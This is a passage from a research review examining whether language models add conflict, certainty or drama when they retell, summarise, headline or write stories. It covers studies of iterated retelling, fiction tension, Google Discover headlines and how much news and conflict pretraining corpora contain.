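Ghafouri and Ferrara print one of the final retellings, which no longer mentions Tran. It replaces the objection with a list of "significant risks", including a high probability of delays and overruns of up to 40 per cent. The model has presented an opponent's prediction as fact and turned the overrun on the parks project into a forecast for the libraries. This is narrative inflation, because nothing in the article supports a high probability of delay, but the model added alarm while removing most of the conflict.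 The divided vote is the only remaining sign that anyone objected.

### Hardened claims

Removing a hedge makes a claim more certain, but it adds conflict only when the claim is about a dispute. "The tram reduces traffic" is more certain than "The tram may reduce traffic", but neither sentence describes opposition. Changing "residents may object" to "residents object", however, turns a possible dispute into a real one. A coder who counts possible disputes as conflict would mark both versions as containing conflict and miss the change.

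Models can make a statement more certain each time they retell it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested five models on single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models raised the certainty of a sentence 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

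Ghafouri and Ferrara found that repeated retelling can make a text more or less assertive. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from extremely tentative to absurdly confident. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions' assertiveness started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. The tentative texts became firmer, and the most confident ones softened by even more. Belem and colleagues may have mostly seen certainty rise because radiologists rarely write as confidently as the most extreme version, which describes its claims as "mathematical fact".

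### Disagreement without people

Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts describes three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data and says that every approach has drawbacks. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained. Words expressing tension, such as "however" and "trade-off", fell from 3.39 to 1.24 per cent of the text, and the share of texts acknowledging a trade-off fell from 100 to 59 per cent.

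Analytical structure replaced it. Words such as "framework" and "pillars" rose from 3.39 to 5.91 per cent, and instructions such as "ensure" and "prioritize" rose from 1.13 to 3.08 per cent. The original contained no numbered lists or bullet points, while the final texts averaged about one each.

The ending they print is a list of three trade-offs, such as "Utility vs. Security". In the original, some observers suggest one thing while others note another, but the ending doesn't attribute a view to anyone. A coder would answer "yes" to the two-sides question for both texts, but "yes" to the disagreement question only for the original. Under the usual rule that one "yes" is enough, the ending would look faithful to the original even though it drops the disagreement between people.

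These averages need some caution because the researchers counted a perspective as surviving only if the text contained at least two of its keywords, so a perspective expressed in different words would count as lost. The average also hides a split between the many chains that turned the debate into an analytical framework and the many that did not. A language model scored each text from 1 (people's viewpoints) to 5 (an analytical framework), and the final texts averaged 3.29 with a standard deviation of 1.88. That is nearly the largest deviation possible for that average, so most of the texts must have scored close to 1 or close to 5.

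Retelling also removed some of the arguments from disputes. Two further texts, one about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes and one about letting a controversial speaker appear at a university, each set out four arguments. The researchers used earlier research into public opinion to classify two arguments in each text as strong and two as weak, and a language model's ratings agreed. They then counted how many of each argument's eight key terms survived. When the arguments appeared together, the strong ones kept 0.25 of their terms, or about two, and the weak ones kept 0.14, or about one. The gap nearly vanished when each argument went through a chain alone.

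The model's retellings kept arguments for and against about equally well (0.19 and 0.20), so they did not favor either side overall. A reader could still learn about the dispute and the obvious arguments, but would be less likely to learn that apartment buildings might reduce car emissions or that local residents might lose their say.

### The career-change posts

The most relevant test for neutral material used posts about changing jobs. In the plainest version, someone announces a move to Seattle for a position at a tech company and says their last day at the old job, after five years there, is 15 March. Like the sentence about Anna Meyer leaving her university, the post doesn't explain the departure, so a model could invent a quarrel to explain it.

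Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions, each more emotional than the last. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rated their emotional intensity on a scale of 1 to 7 before and after the 100 steps.

| Version of the post | Original | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Mild | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Moderate | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| Strong | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Extreme | 6.75 | 3.65 |

The plain post became even plainer, with an average final score of 1.06 over 100 chains. A score of 1 is the lowest possible and means no emotional expression, so at least 94 of the final texts received it. The starting score is less certain, because the same judge gave the post an average of 1.80 in an earlier check, but 1.06 is well below that too.

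Four of the five versions moved towards neutral valence. The strong version began clearly positive (5.89 on a scale from 1 to 7) and ended slightly negative (3.01). The post described its writer as both thrilled and terrified, and the researchers suspect that the fear outlasted the excitement.

The retellings were inaccurate even though their emotion stayed flat. In the printed final retelling of the plain post, 15 March has become a start date, and the person is in the "Immersion" phase of joining the new company and is looking for a home in one of three named areas, which must be close to the light rail line. None of this is in the original, but the additions include no quarrel or setback, so this text is a clear case of a model inventing freely around a neutral source without adding conflict. Nobody coded the other 99 final retellings for conflict, so it is unknown how typical this one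 is.

A companion experiment used five more posts about the same move, each expressing a different emotion. Two of them contain conflict. The angry writer accuses the old employer of betrayal, and the disgusted writer accuses it of corruption. The judge chose the main emotion in each text, and the table shows how often it was still the original one.

| Emotion | After 100 steps | In the version for a human reader |
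|---|---|---|
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The judge recorded emotion, so these results are only indirect evidence of whether the accusations survived. If a text is still angry after 100 steps, the grievance has probably survived. The disgusted post usually became hopeful (61 per cent) or anxious (33 per cent), and a hopeful post about moving to Seattle has probably dropped the claim that the old company was corrupt. The judge had to pick one of five emotions and could not answer "none", which may exaggerate how many texts became hopeful. But the disgusted post's valence also rose from 1.01 to 4.09, which is about neutral, so the labels alone don't explain the change.

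The last step, in which the model wrote for a human reader, changed the anxious post more than the 100 steps before it. In that step, 55 per cent of the anxious texts became hopeful, and their average valence rose to 5.14 from either 2.05 or 2.55 (the paper gives both figures). Anger also turned into hope in 37 per cent of cases. One retelling for a person may remove more conflict than a long series of retellings for machines.

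### What readers noticed

For each of the five topics, about 200 people read either original texts or endings written for a human reader. Readers of the original library article answered 81 per cent of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent for readers of the ending. The ending contained the answers to only two of the questions, and its readers got about 83 per cent of those right, so they scored lower because the information was missing, not because they had forgotten more. Only 1 per cent of them could name Tran as the person who had called the timeline unrealistic, because the ending no longer mentioned Tran. They were also less inclined to think that they had enough information to form an opinion.

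Readers found the retold sweetener texts more credible than the originals. On a scale from 1 to 7, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the tentative text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the confident one. However, almost any sensible rewrite would have seemed more credible, because one original describes sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar" and the other calls its conclusion "an irrefutable fact". Ghafouri and Ferrara also describe the retold texts as more polished, but the survey had no question about polish.

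After retelling, readers' agreement that the text about the campus speaker presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46, and their rating of how genuine the plain career post seemed fell from 5.25 to 3.72. Support for hosting the speaker hardly changed. These comparisons use only one final version of each text, so another of the 100 chains might have given different results.

### Why the older and newer results differ

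Acerbi and Stubbersfield's model favoured bad news, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's mostly flattened emotion. The models are about three years apart, and developers may have trained the newer one towards a calmer style. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that summaries lose emotional wording as training on human feedback proceeds. But the model's age can't be the whole explanation, because Breithaupt and colleagues also used an early ChatGPT, and the emotion in its retellings stayed stable.

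The content of the source probably matters more. The story about the flight to Australia mixed good and bad events, so a model that shortened it had to choose between them. Breithaupt and colleagues used stories that were each mainly happy or mainly sad, so there was less choice between good and bad events. The plain career post contains nothing negative, so a model could make it darker only by inventing something. A model can therefore favour bad news when choosing what to keep and still add none to a neutral text.

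The library article fits this explanation because it contained both good and bad news. The ending that Ghafouri and Ferrara print keeps the warnings about delays and costs but drops the 35 new jobs and the library director's enthusiasm. It looks much like the older result, even though it comes from the newer model.

The instructions also differed. ChatGPT had to shorten a story, while Gemini had to pass on the important parts to another AI agent, which encourages a briefing style in which a person's excitement about a new job may not seem important. Requests to improve a text can increase emotional language. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised people's essays increased positive language by 37 to 54 per cent and negative language by 24 to 38 per cent, while human editors typically changed any emotion category by less than 5 per cent. The finding of muted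 emotion therefore applies to relaying and summarising, but not to every kind of rewriting.

A researcher could separate these explanations by giving one recent model both the flight story and the plain career post, using each instruction in turn. If the model made the flight story more negative but not the post, the source text would be the likely cause. If the result changed with the instruction, the instruction's wording would matter more. Coders could answer the disagreement question after the first retelling as well as the last, since most people ask for only one summary.

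## Requests for stories, headlines and news reports

A person who asks for a summary wants to know what a document contains. Someone who asks for a story expects a character with a problem, and a headline is supposed to make people read on. If a model adds a quarrel to a story or headline, it may only be including what such texts usually contain. Researchers have to work out how much of the conflict is due to the type of text requested before they attribute it to the model.

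Most studies find that language models write happier and less tense stories than people do. This is evidence against a general tendency to add conflict, which should show up in fiction because the request leaves the model almost complete freedom.

### Happy endings

An early study, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024), compared film plots with plots written by GPT-4. The researchers collected 819 synopses of recent English-language films from Wikipedia, excluding well-known films, and disguised the names. GPT-4 then wrote a synopsis from each film's reworded title, genre and opening situation. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis read 440 of the synopses and classified how the main character's fortunes rose and fell.

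| Story arc | Films | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, recovery, final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's plots followed the "man in a hole" arc, in which a character gets into trouble and gets out again. This was also the most common arc among the films. Compared with the films, GPT-4's plots reached the major setback and the climax earlier, and their main characters' emotions were less intense and more positive, especially in the second half.

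An arc describes a character's fortunes but doesn't show whether conflict caused them, since the man in the hole may have fallen in by accident or been pushed by a rival. Most of GPT-4's characters did get into some kind of trouble, but its stories tended not to leave them there.

### Tension in newer models' fiction

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and models have since become better writers. *Fabula*, a 2026 paper about a writing tool developed with professional writers, lists "overly moralistic and predictable endings" among writers' earlier complaints and notes that newer models are improving. But models still write tidy endings. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared characters in stories by people and by models from four families. Most of the human stories left something about their characters unresolved, while the models' characters were more likely to reach a definite conclusion.

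In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured tension by how hard it is to guess a story's ending. After each sentence, one language model wrote 100 possible endings and another checked how many matched the actual ending. With at least 80 per cent of the text revealed, 61 per cent of the guesses were still wrong for stories from *The New Yorker*, compared with about 22 per cent for stories by the top ten models on a creative-writing leaderboard. Two collections of amateur fiction fell in between, at 31 and 38 per cent.

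A story's ending can be hard to guess even when nobody quarrels. In one of the paper's examples, John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a man walks a woman home through the snow and they look out of her window without arguing. With 91 per cent of the story told, the model still got 45 of 100 guesses wrong. The model may also predict other models' stories more easily than a human reader would. Five expert readers largely agreed with the measure, but they rated only six stories, all generated, so their ratings don't test the gap between people and models.

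Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, came closer to measuring conflict. They cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories partway through, had an open model called OLMo 32B continue them, and used a classifier to label the main emotion in every sentence. In the original endings, about 20 per cent of the sentences expressed one of a group of emotions that the researchers call conflict. In the finished model's endings, 7.5 per cent did, while neutral sentences rose from about 29 to 45 per cent. (An earlier version of the model, which had not yet had any training as an assistant, went far the other way, with 47 per cent conflict.)

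These labels still concern emotion, so a character's fury with a lawnmower could count as conflict.

The size of the gap also depends on which models and which human writers are compared. Li and colleagues counted conflict together with surprise and curiosity. The three made up 41 per cent of the sentences in the *New Yorker* endings and about 20 per cent of those in OLMo's. When OLMo continued amateur stories, it fell only 6 or 7 points below the human writers. The finished versions of three other models, from Alibaba, Meta and Google, scored between 33 and 39 per cent on the *New Yorker* stories, not far below the human figure, so OLMo may write unusually little conflict, surprise and curiosity for a language model.

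### Small conflicts that nobody asked for

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The prompt gave only a nationality and a length of 1,500 words. In the typical American story, a woman returns from the big city to her home town and learns that it has a problem, such as residents moving away, a drought, or a developer's plan to knock down its old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she stays. Stories for other countries mostly followed the same plot in different settings.

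Real wars stay in the background or end in reconciliation. In the Israeli stories, the opponents are vague, such as masked people trying to destroy an artwork about peace, or a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels. Soldiers appear in the Palestinian stories. In one, they attack a group of young men, and the villagers respond with peaceful marches, then plant olive trees and hold a festival.

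Rettberg and Wigers stress how weak these conflicts are, but for neutral material it matters just as much that they are there at all, because a model can write less conflict than a novelist and still write more than the facts support. The developer, for example, was not in the prompt. If the same model wrote about a real artist who had moved back to a small town, a developer who threatened the old buildings would be an invention, even if the dispute was mild and ended happily.

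The study can't show how often that would happen. The researchers used one model and essentially one prompt, and they closely read only the stories from four countries, along with samples from many others. They did not count how many stories had an opponent.

Newer models add struggle in much the same way. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines 594 short stories written by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt named an everyday subject, such as online banking or career growth, and asked for a story for an older adult, a younger adult or "a person". The stories about older adults often began with loss, such as a dead husband or absent friends, or with difficulty using technology. Even the cheerful ones tended to present age as an obstacle, as in the sentence by Llama quoted in the paper's title.

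Most of this trouble involves no opponent. In about 55 per cent of the stories about older adults, a younger character helps the protagonist. Some family friction does appear, for instance when a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him it is for his safety. Sojib and colleagues studied stereotypes and who solves the characters' problems, so they did not measure conflict. But "despite her age" would be narrative inflation in a profile of a real woman who changed careers at 70, unless the source described her age as a difficulty.

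Models can also write tenser stories when the prompt asks for them. Tian and colleagues found that including turning points in the writing process improved suspense and engagement by about 40 per cent. Sui and colleagues gave a model a detailed plan of what to withhold from the reader and when, which closed roughly half the gap with *The New Yorker*. The calm of a model's default fiction therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will write when someone asks for a gripping story.

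### News reports written by models

A request for a news report is more ambiguous than a request for a story. The user may want a neutral account, but much of the news in a model's training text is about disputes.

In *Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?* (2024), Nah, Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, on transcripts of CNN and Fox News programmes about abortion and immigration, then prompted it with only the word "abortion" or "immigration". Trained coders judged the overall tone of the generated and real transcripts. For abortion, 31 per cent of the real Fox transcripts were negative, compared with 21 per cent of the generated ones. For CNN, both figures were 17 per cent. For each network, about 10 per cent of the generated transcripts were positive, compared with less than 3 per cent of the real ones.

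Of the four comparisons of tone, only the one for Fox on immigration was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The human transcripts were also much longer than GPT-2's, averaging between about 2,600 and 4,700 words compared with about 500.

Tone is different from conflict, but one detail of the study is relevant to conflict. In the human coverage of abortion, words such as "he" and "she" mostly referred to politicians, including Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. In GPT-2's text they more often referred to "a person" or "a woman", because the model wrote about the issue in general and seldom about politicians' debates. That would tend to reduce conflict between named people. The reason may be GPT-2's poor ability to track who was arguing with whom, more than any tendency toward harmony.

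In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (Johansen and Baumann, 2025), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout rewrote Danish news articles from 2022, as an automated newsroom might rewrite a competitor's stories. The models' articles were between 0.07 and 0.18 standard deviations more positive than the journalists'. This is a small shift. If sentiment follows a bell curve, it would move an average article from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 57th.

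Johansen and Baumann also varied the instructions and measured how similar the articles on one topic were to each other. The human baseline was 0.838. When model rewrites, each based on a single source, replaced half the articles, a request for a news-agency summary lowered the similarity by 0.046, while a request for minimal edits left it almost unchanged. Two requests for "the same news" can therefore produce quite different texts. The measure captures any difference in content or wording, so it doesn't show whether the rewrites became more or less contentious.

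DeepSeek's rewrites left out named people, organisations and places more than twice as often as human adaptations of the same sources did. Rewrites that omit a critic's name may also omit the criticism, as happened with the councilman in the repeatedly retold library article, but nobody checked whether DeepSeek's rewrites did this.

### Headlines

Headlines and summaries give different results. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tested browsers with built-in assistants that summarise the page on screen. Of the articles that used clickbait or sensationalism, 86.6 per cent received a summary without any, while 0.2 per cent of articles received a summary with more of it. These figures are similar to removal and introduction rates, but they measure sensationalism instead of conflict. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the definition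 of clickbait and sensationalism included misleading titles and a summary usually has no title. The summaries were also less engaging than the articles.

Language models write dramatic headlines when asked to. To build training data for *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini real, neutral headlines and told it which clickbait tactic to apply to each. The workflow in *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (2025) specifies a critical or sarcastic tone and gives the model examples such as "Train hits transport bus, scores injured". The drama in these collections follows from the instructions, so it is not evidence that models add drama without being asked.

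In December 2025 Android Authority (2025), following *The Verge*, reported that Google was replacing publishers' headlines with generated ones in Google Discover, the personalised news feed in its phone app. Google presented the generated headlines as a service to readers. The examples below come from Android Authority, 9to5Google (which found one of its own articles retitled), The Decoder and Columbia Journalism Review.

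| What the article was about | Google's headline | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster Qi2 wireless chargers usually make little difference | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | A harm appears |
| Valve's Steam Machine is unlikely to be as cheap as a console | "Steam Machine price revealed" | An announcement appears |
| One AMD graphics card outsold a whole Nvidia series at a German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | One shop's sales become a general victory |
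| The US ban on foreign drones, which had not been reversed | "US reverses foreign drone ban" | The fact is the wrong way round |
| A tactic in the video game *Baldur's Gate 3* | "BG3 players exploit children" | Gamers appear to be abusing children |

The last headline comes closest to adding conflict, since a reader who doesn't recognise the abbreviation will think it is about culprits and victims. The AMD headline describes a rivalry, but so did the original. None of the five invents a disagreement. They are better evidence of inaccuracy and sensationalism than of added conflict. Much of both comes from reducing an article to four or five words, which leaves no room for qualifiers such as "at one German retailer".

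Google first described the headlines as a "small UI experiment" and told *The Verge* that they were meant to help people grasp articles more quickly. The Decoder pointed out that Google's own rules for Discover reject clickbait. 9to5Google reports that Google made the headlines permanent in January 2026 because the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". Android Authority found that many of them still misrepresented the stories. Google maintains that they are titles for "trending topics", but Columbia Journalism Review says they look like headlines and often link to just one story.

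Publishers have a lot at stake. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of their Google traffic rose from 37 to about 68 per cent. But the published examples can't show how common the problem is, because journalists naturally picked the worst ones.

The interviews with Dutch journalists showed that human headline writers aren't a neutral standard either. A fair test would take a large random sample of Discover stories and code the article, the publisher's headline and Google's headline for each. Sobhy's narrow definition, based on explicit verbs of confrontation, would work well for short texts like headlines.

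### One life in four forms

The invented biography of Lena Hartmann can illustrate what each form encourages. Hartmann joined Altenried's planning office in 1988 and published a plan for a university tram line in 1998, the year the mayor, Karl Brandt, opened two bus routes. The line opened in 2006, and Hartmann left in 2010 to teach drawing. The versions below are also invented, and no model wrote them.

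| Request | Without added conflict | With added conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Hartmann worked in the planning office for 22 years and published a plan for a university tram line." | "Hartmann worked in the planning office for 22 years and championed a tram line over the mayor's objections." |
| Headline | "Tram planner leaves town office to teach drawing" | "Tram planner quits after bus row" |
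| Profile | "Eight years after Hartmann published her plan, the tram line opened." | "For eight years, Hartmann fought for a tram that the mayor did not want." |
| Story | "On the day the line opened, Hartmann rode to the university and sketched the other passengers." | "'Buses,' said Brandt, and slid the plan back across the desk." |

The summary leaves the least room for invented conflict, because readers expect it to contain only what is in the source, and "the mayor's objections" is plainly an error. The headline has to present one event as news. Hartmann's departure is the obvious choice, but leaving to teach drawing is not very exciting, and the words "quits after" suggest that another event caused it.

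A profile needs to connect the events it describes. The biography doesn't explain the eight years between the plan and the tram. A long struggle would explain the gap, but so would a slow planning process, which is duller and probably more likely. A profile writer can add conflict just by supplying a motive, without inventing any events.

The story is different because the request permits invention. Both versions contain a scene that the source lacks, and neither misleads a reader who knows that it is fiction. But if someone publishes the second as a true story about Altenried, it misleads readers by giving Brandt an opinion and a bad temper that the source doesn't mention. A prompt such as "tell the story of Lena Hartmann" doesn't make clear whether the user wants fiction or a true account.

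Every form can be written without added conflict, so the form alone doesn't justify adding it. Giving human writers the same four requests would show how much added conflict to expect. Suppose a model adds conflict to 2 per cent of its summaries and 30 per cent of its profiles. If people add it to 2 and 28 per cent, the form accounts for nearly all of the difference between the model's summaries and profiles. If people add it to only 10 per cent of their profiles, the model is adding far more than the request explains, and testing only summaries would not have revealed this.

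No such comparison seems to exist for conflict. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) surveys research that applies theories of narrative to language models, and finds that work on generating stories has paid little attention to non-fiction. Profiles of real people are among the neglected forms, although they must stick to the facts and there is a strong temptation to give them a plot.

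## What the training text may contribute

The simplest explanation for added conflict is that the pretraining corpus contains a lot of news, news stories favour conflict, and models learn from them to write conflict into other material. Researchers can check the first two claims by counting. The third is harder to check because it concerns what a model does with a pattern after learning it.

### How much of the corpus is news

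Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4, a corpus made from Common Crawl and used to train the T5 models, and ranked websites by how much text each contributed. Google's patent database came first, and the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Al Jazeera were all in the top 25. The audit doesn't estimate how much of C4 is news. It found that about 15 per cent of the BBC opening sentences in XSum's test set appeared in C4 word for word, so the corpus includes the kind of sentence a summariser has to write.

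Any estimate depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. Filtering reduced the English text behind C4 from 1.1 billion documents to 365 million, a third of the original number, and from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion, a ninth. One filter discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. It removed 8 per cent of the documents that the other filters had kept, but 21 per cent of the tokens.

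Because a model learns by predicting tokens, a genre's share of the tokens matters more than its share of the documents. If a fifth of a corpus's documents were 400-word news stories and the rest were 1,000-word pages, news would make up 20 per cent of the documents but only 9 per cent of the words.

By chance, 9 per cent is also a good recent estimate for English web text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, such as news article, personal blog and tutorial. They also examined what two popular quality filters would keep. FineWeb-Edu tends to keep educational pages, and DCLM-fasttext tends to keep text that resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. The table gives shares of tokens for some formats.

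| Format | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Profiles, editorials, essays, obituaries and similar non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Both filters reduce the share of news articles, and DCLM-fasttext cuts it by more than half. But profiles, editorials and obituaries belong to a separate category, which grows under both filters. If all of that category counted as news, the total would rise from 15.6 per cent before filtering to 20.4 per cent after FineWeb-Edu, so whether the share of news rises or falls depends on what counts as news. These totals are upper limits, since the category also includes memoirs and essays by writers who aren't journalists. Profiles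 and obituaries may matter more for biographies than daily news does, because they tell the stories of people's lives.

Other ways of filtering can change the share of news much more. In the web text that *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) examines, news and editorials make up 88.9 per cent of the tokens in highly time-sensitive pages, but only 1.8 per cent of those in pages whose content isn't specific to any culture. A developer who selects for durable or universal text will therefore remove most of the news, perhaps without meaning to.

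The share of news in training text also varies with language. News made up between 8 and 28 per cent of the tokens in different parts of the corpus for *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), according to a classifier with 78 per cent accuracy. News was the largest genre in all seven South Slavic web corpora in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026).

The supply of news may also be shrinking. *Infini-News* (2026) covers 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive. The number of articles per month peaked at 18.1 million in November 2022 and fell from 2023 onward, possibly because many publishers began blocking the crawler.

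Even open documentation often leaves the question unanswered. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorts 8 trillion tokens of web text by topic and quality but not by format, so its categories don't separate a news report about politics from a blog post about it. Companies that sell the leading models generally publish no breakdown.

### How much of the news is conflict

Estimates of conflict in the news vary at least as widely. Burscher and colleagues reported a conflict frame in 61 per cent of Dutch political stories. Pew Research Center found one in 14 per cent of crime stories on the front pages of seven American newspapers at the height of a presidential impeachment. Another 26 per cent had a wrongdoing frame, which the study counted separately, and 22 per cent were straight news.

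These figures are for whole articles. Counts by paragraph are much lower (4.2 per cent in the Swiss referendum pages, for example), partly because an article about a dispute also has paragraphs about other things.

Nobody seems to have coded a representative sample of the news in a web corpus for conflict frames. There are reasons to expect less conflict in that news than in front-page politics. Sport was the most common news topic in most of the South Slavic corpora, and a match report describes a contest but not necessarily a disagreement. Government outlets are also well represented. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million state-media articles found in FineWeb, a widely used collection of training text. The Dutch figure may be a poor guide to how such outlets report on their own ministers.

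### Conflict outside the news

News need not be the main source of conflict in a corpus. Suppose news makes up 9 per cent of the text, and 40 per cent of the news contains conflict, compared with 10 per cent of everything else. News containing conflict would then make up 3.6 per cent of the corpus and other text containing conflict 9.1 per cent, so removing every news article would leave most of the conflict in place.

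In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) used a program to rate how central conflict was, from 1 to 5, to each of about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens. Reddit posts and the books in Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works, scored high, while Wikipedia scored low. Among topics, crime and law scored high. The program's ratings of conflict agreed with a person's almost as well as people's ratings agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.72 compared with 0.77).

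The researchers' definition of conflict is broader than a conflict frame and includes inner struggles and struggles against institutions, technology or the weather. Most scores were still close to 1, even though the researchers had deliberately over-represented narrative passages, so the typical passage of web text contains little conflict of any kind.

Passages that focused on a change in someone's condition also tended to contain more conflict (a correlation of roughly 0.5). A model that has learned this association might be more likely to write about trouble in a biography whenever its subject leaves a university or a planning office. This is conjecture, and Johnson and colleagues stress that they did not establish any causal link between the training text and what models write.

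### Why the corpus average does not settle the matter

A model's output doesn't simply reflect the average of its corpus. The prompt contains clues about the kind of text that should follow, and the model's predictions depend on them. In simplified form:

chance of conflict = the sum, over all genres, of (chance of the genre given the prompt × chance of conflict in that genre)

The table works through an invented corpus with three genres.

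| | News | Encyclopedia | Everything else | Overall chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of conflict in the genre | 50% | 4% | 10% | |
| Share of the corpus | 10% | 5% | 85% | 13.7% |
| Chance of the genre, given a biography prompt | 5% | 90% | 5% | 6.6% |
| Chance of the genre, given a headline prompt | 90% | 0% | 10% | 46% |

For the biography prompt, the sum is 0.05 × 50 + 0.90 × 4 + 0.05 × 10, or 6.6 per cent. The headline prompt gives 46 per cent, seven times as much, from the same corpus. More than a third of the conflict in the biographies (2.5 of the 6.6 points) comes from the 5 per cent chance that the model continues the prompt as news. An ambiguous request such as "tell the story of Lena Hartmann" could raise that chance considerably.

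Adding news to this corpus would change the results only modestly. If the share of news doubled while the other genres shrank in proportion and the prompts stayed the same, the biography figure would rise from 6.6 to about 9 per cent. The headline figure would rise only from 46 to 48 per cent, because the prompt already makes news by far the most likely genre.

Genre also helps to explain why the systems fine-tuned on BBC stories had lower framing rates, even though they had seen more news. But it is a crude explanation, because texts within a genre differ. The passages that Johnson and colleagues rated varied about 89 per cent as much within a single format as they did across the whole sample.

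The formula also leaves out the source, which should matter most in a summary. Many news stories contain conflict because the events did, and the Dutch conflict stories contained fairly little visible intervention by journalists. But the corpus usually contains the story without a full record of the event, so a model has little opportunity to learn which disputes a reporter found and which the reporter added. It can easily learn that stories about a mayor and a new tram line tend to include an objection. A model could therefore plausibly learn to invent quarrels even if the news it was trained on was accurate.

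### How models continue biased and neutral sentences

*Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?* (Patel and Pavlick, 2021) shows how much a few words in a prompt can change what a model writes next. The experiment used 11,735 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia's editing history. Each pair contained a sentence that editors considered biased and their more neutral version, which differed by one to five words. Four sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3 continued each sentence three times.

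In one pair, the biased version began "They point out that" and the neutral one "They note that". Both then said that many soldiers in the American Revolution were ordinary citizens with their own guns. After "point out", GPT-2 wrote that they "used their guns to shoot dead American soldiers" when arrested. After "note", it described veterans who were eager to help the government. One pair is weak evidence, but it illustrates the kind of difference that interested Patel and Pavlick.

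They measured sentiment and word choice, not conflict. A classifier labelled the sentences that GPT-3 wrote:

| Prompt | Negative | Positive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| Neutral | 30% | 16% | 54% |

(The paper gives the two neutral percentages the other way round, but the rows then don't add up to 100.) Biased prompts led to more emotional text in both directions. They did not reliably lead to different subjects, and scores for rude or sensitive language were only slightly higher (0.19 compared with 0.16 for the largest GPT-2). Model size made no clear difference.

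The neutral prompts matter more for the hypothesis about news. The same classifier labelled 20 per cent of those prompts negative and 30 per cent of GPT-3's continuations negative, while the positive share rose from 13 to 16 per cent. This is weak evidence that a model can make neutral material more negative, because a continuation has to introduce something new and a summary does not. News may have contributed, since six of the fifteen largest websites in GPT-2's training text belonged to news organisations, including the BBC and CNN. But Patel and Pavlick had no model trained without news, so they could not separate its influence from that of blogs, forums or fiction.

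### What would test the cause

The C4 audit provides some evidence that a corpus's tone affects a model's answers. Dodge and colleagues asked a question-answering model to choose between ethnic groups in questions such as which of two people was a bad driver. Its answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and the least favourable for "Arab". In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotional words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent near "Arab". This 7.5-point gap was only 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and was absent from Al Jazeera articles. The match between the corpus and the answers is a correlation, and it concerns sentiment towards groups, not conflict.

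Comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its finished version would separate the effect of the corpus from that of later training. If the base model added conflict to neutral sources and the finished one did not, pretraining would be the likely origin. Li and colleagues' experiment with stories is consistent with this, since the version of OLMo without assistant training wrote far more conflict than the human writers did, but the labels measured emotion in fiction. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so a researcher would have to give both versions an article followed by a heading such as "Summary", which is itself a clue about the genre.

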